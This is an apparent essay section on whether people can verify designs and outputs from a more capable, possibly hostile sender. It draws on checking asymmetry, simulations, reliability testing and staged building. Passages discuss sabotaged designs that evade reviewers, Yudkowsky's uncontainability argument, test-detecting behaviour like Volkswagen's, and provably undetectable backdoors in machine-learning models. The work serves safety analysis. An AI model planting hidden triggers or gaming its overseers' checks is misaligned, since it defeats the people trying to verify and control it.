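It is even less clear that buyers were making a mistake. Wentworth noted that a second hose costs about $20, while a unit costs $300–500. One commenter, an engineer, objected that even with one hose the unit had cooled the room to about 66°F, colder than most people want. Buyers could already choose a two-hose unit, though another commenter found only three among 694 models at a large Dutch retailer, in a country where people need air conditioning on only a few days a year. A third commenter had bought a one-hose unit despite knowing about the flaw.

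Later product tests are inconclusive. The *SereneLife SLPAC8 Air Conditioner Review* (2025) says that single-hose units are at a disadvantage in cooling efficiency. But in the *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review*, from the same website, a two-hose unit looks better on paper than a Black+Decker unit and performs about equally poorly. The two units also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second hose.

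The episode shows how easily a check can measure the wrong thing, though it is weak evidence that buyers can't judge air conditioners. Wirecutter's test, the official rating and Wentworth's own experiment all measured the wrong thing. Wentworth concluded that whatever measure someone picks will fail to capture what they meant it to, especially on the first try.

### Which tasks are easy to check?

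In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives examples in which checking an output is easier than producing it, about as hard, or harder. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. The diet "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

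Wei is mainly interested in training. He argues that developers can train an AI system to do a task more easily if the task has these properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Developers can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly better score.

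He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests can replace much of the work of reading code.

Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, prepared 68 open problems in this way by assembling Lean statements of them. It took 50 statements from an existing Google collection, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that the statements may contain errors.

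Wei's fourth property is the hardest to confirm, because the recipient has to compare the check with another measure of quality. He says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. They can see whether photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely. If developers trained an AI system to build websites that pass the layperson's check, the training would not reward improvements that laypeople can't see.

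### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath seems to have Wei's first four properties. It consists of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. An AI model submits a short program that produces its answer, and a computer compares the answer with the key.

Expert mathematicians had peer-reviewed every problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags were valid. A month later, after a human review, it released a new version. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

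If the earlier sample was typical, the second reviewers had found only about one in eight of the problems that later needed fixing. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI may have counted smaller errors the second time, but even a third is far more than one in 20. Other mathematicians had written the problems, so the experts weren't dealing with a hostile sender or work far beyond their ability.

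Both sides can cite this result. AI-assisted review found errors that experts had missed, and people then worked through the flagged problems in about a month, much as Christiano proposes. But until then, hardly anyone had reason to think that so many problems were wrong, which is Wentworth's point about failures that nobody notices. Mathematicians have also missed errors in famous results. For eleven years, they generally accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map.

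OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture supports Christiano better. Outside mathematicians could verify it, even though people had failed to settle the conjecture for 80 years, as The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* notes. Checking it still took expert work. According to the computer scientist Cal Newport, whose account Marcus relays in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, mathematicians had to find the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrite it as a shorter, more standard proof.

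OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October are harder to judge. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more. He adds that the model's reasoning shows it spending much of its effort on verification. But mathematicians hadn't read most of the manuscripts closely, which weakens his first argument, and FrontierMath shows that a low count of known errors can mean little. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean verification first.

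An AI checker can also reject work without helping anyone find out whether it is wrong. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the headline results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model's reply called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This doesn't show that the result is false, and such a verdict is useful to a recipient only if it names a step that somebody can examine. Acceptance by a model is also limited evidence, as Sedoc and colleagues' experiment showed.

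### Chosen tasks, ordinary errors and hostile senders

Christiano's claim is strongest for tasks that the recipient chooses. A recipient can accept only work that comes with a certificate, a formal proof, or a result it can test, though it must then do the remaining work itself or go without it. Wentworth is right that checking is easy in this case because of how the recipient chose the tasks, but the results are no less useful.

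When an honest sender makes ordinary mistakes, reviewing the work usually takes less effort than producing it, and the review will catch some of the mistakes. Checking is easier in that sense, but the recipient still doesn't know how many mistakes remain. Experience with FrontierMath suggests that even careful experts can badly underestimate that number. A recipient can estimate it better by planting known errors in similar work and counting how many its reviewers find, though reviewers may be better at finding planted errors than real ones.

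Checking an output can be easier than producing it and still not be good enough against a hostile sender. Suppose a group of engineers could never have designed a certain power plant but can spot nine out of ten sabotaged designs for it. Checking is far easier for them than designing, but a sender who can predict what they will look for can send a sabotaged design that they will miss.

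## Why can a readable blueprint still hide what the machine will do?

Engineers who review a power plant design know the physics behind it, even if they couldn't have designed the plant themselves. A blueprint from a far more capable sender might use physics that its readers don't know. They could then follow every line of the drawing and still not know what the machine does.

### An air conditioner in the tenth century

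Suppose someone in the tenth century receives a complete design for an air conditioner, together with the tools and materials to build it. They could copy every part. They could also see that a pump drives a fluid around a closed loop of pipe, through one coil inside the house and another outside. But nothing in the drawing would lead them to expect cold air. (Writers on AI safety have also set this story in the eleventh and thirteenth centuries.)

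The tenth-century reader doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature. The pump compresses the fluid, which makes it hotter than the outdoor air, so it gives off heat in the outdoor coil. A valve then lowers the pressure, which makes the fluid colder than the room, so it absorbs heat in the indoor coil. *Air Conditioners*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, describes this as using work to transfer heat from cold to hot. People in the tenth century had only ever seen heat flow from hot things to cold ones, so they would have understood at once why someone might run stream water through the living room to cool it.

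Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the example to define an agent as *strongly cognitively uncontainable* for a recipient if it knows facts the recipient doesn't and can use them in strategies the recipient wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Seeing the strategy beforehand doesn't help a recipient who lacks those facts.

An agent can be hard to predict without being uncontainable in this strong sense. Nobody could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its opponent could study each move afterward using rules both sides knew. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. An agent can therefore be uncontainable in one field and easy to contain in another.

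There are two main arguments for expecting strong uncontainability in many fields. The first is that some fields, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood. Many of the tricks people have found for exploiting human psychology came as a surprise. The second is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the technology of the twentieth, though they were the same species as the people who developed it, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws of nature.

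However, people understand some fields very well, including chemistry. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence about what the most capable agents can do. That absence would be even harder to explain if physics allowed faster-than-light travel.

The historical argument seems weaker for well-tested physics than for psychology. Since Newton, physicists have mostly discovered new laws in conditions nobody had tested, such as enormous speeds or tiny distances, and engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges. People in the tenth century had no comparable theory of heat, and people today may understand their own brains about as poorly as people then understood heat.

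### Four gaps between a drawing and a machine

Readers of a blueprint may fail to predict what the machine will do because they don't know all the relevant laws. They may also misapply laws they know, overlook an effect that arises only when the parts work together, or ignore the machine's surroundings.

**Unknown laws and facts.** The missing knowledge can be as small as one property of one substance. In September 1944 the first large reactor for making plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State, started up, gradually lost power and shut down within about a day. Some of the world's best physicists had worked on the design, but they hadn't known that xenon-135, a gas that forms while the reactor runs, absorbs neutrons extraordinarily well. The problem could be overcome only because cautious engineers had added about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' calculations called for.

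Even a machine's designers can apply known laws wrongly and fail to predict what it will do. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had designed the bomb. According to the laboratory's *66 years ago*, they had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives a best guess of 6 megatons and an estimated range of 4 to 8, so the actual yield was almost twice the top of that range.

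In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) call the usual explanation false. It holds that Bravo's designers overlooked lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and release tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Scientists did know little about this reaction. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the likelihood of one form of it at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction, though by July a Los Alamos report was close to the modern value. But modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described the behaviour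 of materials under pressure, but say the real reason may never be fully understood. If it was a property that nobody had measured, Bravo is more like Hanford than like a case of a misapplied law.

A blueprint can describe every part clearly without showing how the parts will behave together in use. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and swayed so much under its first crowds that its operators closed it two days later. No single part was faulty. People push slightly sideways with each step, and when the deck began to move, they adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it move more. Later tests showed that the swaying stayed small until the number of walkers passed a critical level, then grew rapidly. Neither a drawing of a cable or a pier nor a test with one pedestrian shows this.

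Even a perfect drawing of the Bravo bomb would have left out the wind and the nearby islands, which helped determine whom the bomb harmed. Within hours of the test, radioactive fallout reached several inhabited islands. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history of the test, reports that about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation and that the authorities had to evacuate three atolls.

The air conditioner is another example. Colby College's *A fridge, nothing special, right?* (2015) recounts that early refrigerators used ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide as their fluids, and that manufacturers later switched to Freon. Those fluids are poisonous, while Freon is neither very toxic nor flammable, so a careful reviewer around 1930 would have welcomed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from gases like Freon destroys ozone high in the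 atmosphere. Nothing in an air conditioner's blueprint would have prompted a reviewer to think about the ozone layer.

### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

A formal proof can cover every case at once, but the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm conclusively, he argued, because an algorithm is a logical structure. A running program, however, is a physical process, and people learn how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. A proof therefore applies to a model of the machine and cannot guarantee how the physical machine will behave.

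Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it. They said that he had attacked a straw man, because researchers in the field didn't claim to give absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had made such a claim. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program could, in principle, be worked out from its text by pure deduction.

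The quotation in circulation leaves out the words "in any given environment", which Hoare used when writing about executing the program. A mathematician pointed this out to the logician Jon Barwise, who had repeated the shorter version. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise replied that restoring the words doesn't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean a real computer's surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Deduction can cover the description, but somebody still has to check whether it matches the real surroundings.

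Other critics accepted that proofs about machines aren't certain but denied that this matters much. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is small enough to ignore, and that rejecting all such models would make physical science impossible. Dobson and Randell said that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error can't occur. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) replies that verification compares a program with a specification, so if the specification permits every behaviour, a one-line proof shows that any program meets it. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but such a specification is useless to a recipient.

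Barwise's own view, that program verification is applied mathematics, seems the most sensible. Its results are as reliable as the fit between the model and what it describes, and for computers the fit is unusually good, partly because engineers build them to match the model. A logic gate treats a whole range of voltages as a 1, so small physical irregularities disappear instead of adding up. A recipient can't expect an unfamiliar machine to have been built this way, and has to find a model that fits it.

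The fit is much worse for whatever a computer controls. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, gives the example of a program that directs landing aircraft. Whether the program issues the right instructions for the information it receives is a mathematical question, but safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, the pilots obeying and every aircraft using the system. Only a theory of pilots and aircraft would let us deduce whether the landings will be safe. Barwise thought that modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with describing the users of a system.

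A sender could prove from a set of equations that a reactor design never exceeds a certain temperature. The recipient would still have to establish that the equations describe the real metal and coolant, and that the builders will follow the design.

### What a simulation adds

A typical simulation divides a machine and its surroundings into small cells, then applies the known laws to each cell and its neighbours over many tiny steps of time. Because it calculates all the parts together, it can reveal effects that no single part shows. It also lets a recipient try conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to create. For example, Bates and Chadwick could calculate how much one component of the fuel had contributed to an explosion 70 years earlier.

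But a simulation can't include anything its programmers left out. A simulation of the Millennium Bridge that treated pedestrians as fixed weights would have shown a steady bridge. If tenth-century scholars had programmed a supercomputer with everything they believed about heat, it would have shown the air conditioner's pump running and the room staying warm. Using a faster computer or smaller cells would make these results more precise without correcting the error.

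Comparing two independent programs helps find mistakes in one of them, which is why Bates and Chadwick asked Livermore for a check. The comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake in measurements that both programs use. A sender could also use the sum-check protocol to prove that it ran a simulation correctly, but this proof wouldn't show that the equations describe the world accurately.

The error range that comes with a calculation has the same weakness. Bravo's range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably allowed for uncertainties that the designers knew about, and it can't have allowed enough for flaws in the calculation itself. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether a court could stop a particle collider that might destroy the world, asks if the collider's safety arguments could be flawed in the same way. (It gives a version of the lithium-7 explanation for Bravo, but its question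 doesn't depend on it.)

When a simulation predicts a very low risk, the chance that the simulation is wrong can matter more than the risk it predicts. Suppose a simulation gives a machine a one in a billion chance of exploding, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulation is badly wrong, in which case the machine has one chance in 100 of exploding. Multiplying the last two probabilities gives one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the simulated risk. Lowering the simulated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total risk.

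A designer that searches through many candidates also tends to find the places where a simulation is wrong. In a 2002 experiment at the University of Sussex, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to search for a circuit that produced a regular signal. They tested the candidates on real hardware, and one of the successful circuits worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computer equipment. A simulation of the circuit alone would not have shown this, because the source of the signal was outside the circuit. A hostile sender with a copy of the recipient's simulation could look for such gaps on purpose.

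### Yudkowsky's argument about uninspectable outputs

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much more general conclusion in an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that humans can't inspect the output of an advanced AI to find out whether its consequences will be good. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI is smarter than people in the field where they use it, so they can't think through all the options it considers or see all the consequences of its output.
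2. The output takes effect through the real world, which is huge and which people know only partly.
3. An output that achieves something people can't yet achieve makes use of facts they don't know.
4. People's own knowledge is therefore not enough to work out everything that the output will do.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with outputs powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he thinks people can't check any of them before use. In one of his examples, a design for molecular machinery contains hidden code for a new superintelligence. A human wouldn't notice the code, though a superhuman checker might.

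His first premise is plausible for an AI much more capable than its users, but many checks don't require the recipient to retrace the sender's thinking. Someone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without knowing which other factors the sender tried. The premise is a serious problem only when the property being checked depends on a long chain of consequences, as "good for us" does.

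The second premise is true of everything people do. Nobody fully knows the world in which a bridge stands, yet engineers approve bridges with good reason. The argument works only if the unknown part of the world affects this particular output and a hostile sender knows how to exploit that effect.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that this is normal, because most things in the real world are connected to many others. Someone who wants to win a real game of chess can play well, but can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Not every connection can be exploited, though. A pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon through gravity, but an AI presumably couldn't isolate any effect it could control. The entry proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if it has more complicated options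 than reporting which statements have proofs. It is an unfinished draft and gives no calculation for that figure.

The third premise has a weak sense and a strong one. Yudkowsky says that the AI knows, at the least, that a certain series of actions leads to the result people want. In this weak sense, the premise is almost always true, but it doesn't prevent the recipient from checking the output. A new wing shape may be hard to find and still obey equations that engineers have used for decades. Christiano's examples of researchers who recognise ideas they couldn't have had also fit the weak sense. The conclusion follows only in the strong sense, in which the output depends on laws or facts that the recipient still doesn't know after reading the design.

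Some recipients could learn those facts. Yudkowsky himself writes that if people got hold of a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build a safe superintelligence within six months. He compares these ideas to a formula that replaces every negative number with zero, which made neural networks easier to train but took researchers decades to adopt. A tenth-century reader could have understood an air conditioner after a few lessons about pressure and heat. But people would rely on the textbook because they assume its authors are honest, whereas a hostile sender could teach them true physics and leave out the part that matters.

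Yudkowsky also claims that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that field. This is too strong for mathematics, where people have confirmed formal proofs they couldn't have found, but it is more convincing for plans that act on the whole world. He adds that people couldn't guarantee they fully understood the plans of even an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. That seems right, and it means much of the difficulty comes from the sender's hostility and the breadth of the task, two problems that superhuman intelligence makes worse.

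### Limits that hold for every design

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a recipient has to foresee what a design will do. That isn't necessary if a known law limits what any design could do. No chemical process, however clever its inventor, turns lead into gold. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, but what makes an atom lead is the 82 protons in its nucleus, and gold has 79. Removing a proton takes roughly a million times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction provides per atom. A recipient can reject every blueprint for a chemical gold-maker without reading it. (Particle accelerators have turned lead into gold in tiny amounts, but that isn't chemistry.)

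Conservation of energy sets a similar limit. Explain that Stuff's *Air conditioners* explains why leaving the refrigerator open can't cool a kitchen. The heat it draws in comes out at the back, and the electricity it uses adds more. The same limit applies to any cooling machine in a closed room, even one that uses unknown physics, as long as energy conservation holds. The machine might cool the air for a while by storing heat inside itself, but to keep cooling it, the machine has to send energy out of the room.

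These limits work like proofs of "never" claims, since they cover every design at once. They also depend on a trusted base of assumptions. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded from the energy sources he knew that the Sun had almost certainly lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Energy conservation was correct, but Thomson's list of energy sources didn't include nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet.

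A limit can also be certain but too high to be useful. If a sealed one-kilogram device runs on chemistry alone, it can't release much more energy than a few kilograms of TNT. If the recipient knows only that the device obeys Einstein's E = mc², the limit is about 21 megatons, more than the Castle Bravo nuclear test released. The recipient can rely on the lower limit only if it establishes that no nuclear reaction takes place. It can be fairly confident of this if it builds the device itself from ordinary stable materials and runs it at everyday temperatures and pressures, because people have handled those materials under those conditions for centuries.

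Limits on energy and mass are most useful for designs with small, local effects, such as a steel bracket. The recipient can supply the steel, calculate the load the bracket will bear and make it thicker than necessary, and has little reason to fear that the shape alone will do anything surprising. A heat exchanger made of familiar metals and filled with water is nearly as safe. But if the design calls for a new fluid, the recipient also has to consider what happens when the fluid leaks, as the history of Freon shows.

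The limits are much less reassuring for machines that copy themselves. If a one-gram machine and its copies doubled in number every day, they would weigh more than 1,000 tonnes after 30 days, given enough raw material. The energy in the first gram doesn't limit the damage, because the copies draw energy and material from their surroundings. Living things already copy themselves this way, so no known law of physics rules it out.

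Energy limits also don't help much with machines that act through people or computers. The text on a ten-watt screen might persuade an engineer to change the settings of a power station. The proof-only system in Arbital's entry is meant to avoid this problem by reporting only whether a statement has a proof. The recipient could restrict hardware in a similar way by removing every screen, antenna and programmable chip that it can't explain. But it might still miss an antenna, since the Sussex circuit shows that part of a circuit can work as one without looking like one.

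A recipient can therefore stay fairly safe by accepting a design only if it can explain every part, knows the materials, and has already tested the conditions in which the design will be used. But it would then reject some of the most valuable designs, as the tenth-century builder would have rejected the air conditioner.

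## What can building and testing show?

The tenth-century builder could also build the air conditioner without understanding it and switch it on. Within minutes, he would feel the room get colder. A trial can show that a machine works even when its users don't know the laws behind it. But one success proves only that the machine can cool a room. It doesn't prove that the machine will never hurt anyone, because a pipe could still leak later.

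### Three billion hours without a failure

Testers can use a run without failures to estimate an upper limit on a machine's failure rate. Suppose the rate is a constant λ per hour, so the machine is no more likely to fail in its thousandth hour than in its first. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which is about 5% when λt equals 3. If the rate were higher than 3/t, the machine would have had a better than 95% chance of failing at least once. A tester who sees no failures in t hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/t.

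After 1,000 hours (about six weeks) without a failure, the upper bound is 3 failures per 1,000 hours, so the machine might still break down every two weeks on average. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the tester would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Some machines have to be that reliable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most frequently quoted requirement is probably civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The limit isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

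Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. With 10,000 copies, 3 billion hours of testing take 34 years. Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive. Extra copies of a program are also useful only if they receive different inputs, because identical programs give identical answers to the same input.

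Testing is feasible when people seldom use a system but can test it quickly. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system receives one input a day. If testers can try ten inputs per second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system already receives at least ten inputs per second in normal use, so testing at that speed saves no time. Somebody also has to work out the right response to each test input, which can take longer than running the test.

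Repairing each fault that turns up doesn't close the gap either. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that cause rare failures take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give a tester confidence that it hasn't.

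Three teams could also write the same program separately, and the recipient could use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. A recipient who asks one sender for three designs has even less reason to expect independent faults.

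Regulators know about this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry's guidelines were more practical. Under them, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times a plant needs it, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. By the same formula, about 30,000 successful trials would be enough to support that figure.

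### What earlier knowledge of the design adds

Engineers open new bridges without testing them for 340,000 years because they already know a lot about bridges. A Bayesian tester starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and adjusts these probabilities after seeing the results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this tester should give the machine a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one.

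They then ask what a tester would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the tester must already believe the chance is 46%. The test adds only 4 percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources.

For many physical things, confidence in untested cases can come from a well-tested theory and a safety margin. If a steel bracket holds two tonnes, it will almost certainly hold one, because strain increases smoothly with load. One test at a high load then covers all the lower loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity. A program can handle the numbers 4,999 and 5,001 correctly and crash on 5,000, so passing a test with a large number is weak evidence that the program will handle smaller ones.

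Confidence can also come from the designer's record. If a tester starts with no opinion about a design method, and the method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next design still has a one in twelve chance of failing. This calculation assumes that each design has the same chance of success. A hostile sender can break that assumption by supplying ten excellent designs and sabotaging the eleventh.

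### Machines that behave differently in use

The 3/t bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that testers had no method for converting a result from one setting to another. If a pump runs for a year on clean water, the bound can't be used to estimate how long it would last on sea water.

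A designer can also exploit the difference between test conditions and ordinary use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy after measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

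Testing under real conditions exposes this trick only if the testers happen to create the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour. A program might work perfectly until it receives one particular 128-bit number that only the sender knows and that random tests would almost certainly miss. Cryptographers led by Shafi Goldwasser proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a machine-learning model can plant behaviour of this kind that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

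A recipient can sometimes keep the trigger from arriving. For example, it is hard to send a secret number to a program that receives only temperature readings rounded to whole degrees. But the trigger could be the thousandth day of operation or a pattern of wear inside the machine, which the recipient can't filter out. A tester can set the machine's clock forward, but can't safely assume the machine has no other way of measuring time.

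### When people can safely build in stages

Engineers rarely go straight from a drawing to a full-size machine. They test a sample, build a prototype, put a few copies into service and build more if nothing goes wrong. Each stage limits the damage from a mistake, provided that four conditions hold:

- **The effects stay local.** A failure harms only the test site, or people who have accepted the risk.
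- **People can reverse the effects.** They can switch the machine off and repair or remove what it has done.
- **The effects are slow enough to notice.** People have time to see a problem and stop before it grows.
- **Scale doesn't change the effects.** A thousand machines, or one that is a thousand times larger, behave as the small trial suggests.

A new alloy comes close to meeting all four. A laboratory can melt a few hundred grams, pull some samples apart and bend others a million times, and nobody gets hurt if they crack. The manufacturer can then use the alloy for handrails before using it for aircraft wings. Scale still matters somewhat, because a thick casting cools more slowly than a thin one and can be more brittle, but engineers know this and can test a thick piece too. Slow corrosion is a bigger problem, since it may appear only after the alloy is in thousands of buildings.

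A bridge meets the conditions less well. If engineers double every dimension, the bridge weighs eight times as much but its supports have only four times the cross-section, so each square centimetre carries twice the load. A small model can therefore stand even when the full-size bridge would collapse. Engineers correct for this with calculations and load the finished bridge gradually before opening it. Even so, London's Millennium Bridge was steady with a few walkers but swayed with a crowd. Closing it was enough to stop the swaying, because the effect was local and reversible.

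Small changes to a proven bridge are usually safer than a new design, but they can give engineers false confidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that wasn't designed for it. Several small improvements that each look harmless can add up to a design that nobody has tested as a whole.

A machine that copies itself in the open can fail all four conditions. The copies spread, collecting all of them may be impossible, and a population that doubles every day can outgrow any response. Copying errors too rare to appear in a trial also become common as the population grows. A thousand successful copyings show only that an error occurs in fewer than about three copyings in a thousand. If a dangerous error occurs once in a billion copyings, it will happen about a thousand times by the time the population has doubled 40 times, to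 about a trillion machines. A sealed container keeps the first trial local only if it holds, because a single escaped copy is enough to start the spread.

Machines that don't copy themselves can fail these conditions too. The Castle Bravo test itself caused the harm. Freon passed every trial in people's kitchens, but its damage to the ozone layer became apparent only after decades of use around the world.

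### Proteins, antennas and powders

People already judge some AI-made designs by building them, including proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used an AI system called RFdiffusion to design such proteins for five targets. The researchers ordered DNA for each design, had bacteria make the protein and measured whether it stuck. They tried fewer than 100 designs per target, and about 19% succeeded, roughly a hundred times the rate of their previous method. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported success with seven of eight targets using its system AlphaProteo. Between 9% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target.

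These rates are hard to compare because laboratories choose different targets and different thresholds for how strongly a protein must stick. But within each experiment, the test shows whether the protein sticks without anyone having to trust the AI system. Little is lost if a design fails. However, the human body contains tens of thousands of other proteins, and a test against one target doesn't show whether the new protein also sticks to any of them or triggers an immune response. Drug developers use staged building to look for such effects, first in animals and then in small groups of volunteers.

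Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals, are an example with more familiar physics. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues published an AI method that designs the metal structures on these chips. It treats the metal as a grid of tiny squares, each present or absent, and searches for a pattern with the required electrical behaviour. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows 2^400 patterns. The resulting designs look random, and Sengupta said people can't really understand them, but the designs can work better than human ones. He warned that the method makes mistakes that people have to correct.

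Engineers can check the patterns without understanding them. They can simulate a pattern using the equations of electromagnetism, which engineers have relied on for more than a century, then have the chip made and measure it. If they measure only the frequencies the chip is meant to use, they won't find out whether it interferes with other frequencies. They can extend the measurements because they know what interference is and how to look for it.

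With new materials, it can be hard to tell even what the test has produced. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. AI systems planned recipes for compounds that computer calculations had predicted, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted the results. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab performed 21 experiments a day for 17 days, and that its team claimed to have made 41 of the 58 target compounds.

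The software identified each powder by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal, and the angles at which they emerge reveal the spacing. An analyst proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would produce and adjusts the structure until the two patterns match. But similar structures can produce similar patterns. If two metals share the same positions at random, instead of each having its own, the powder may be a known compound.

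Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They found four common shortfalls in the analysis and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, according to 404 Media. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended its results but conceded that a human could do a higher-quality analysis of the X-ray data, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

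In *Author Correction*, published later in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team respond to doubts about the structures and their novelty. The article's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". Briefly's *Author correction*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports that a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. It adds that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

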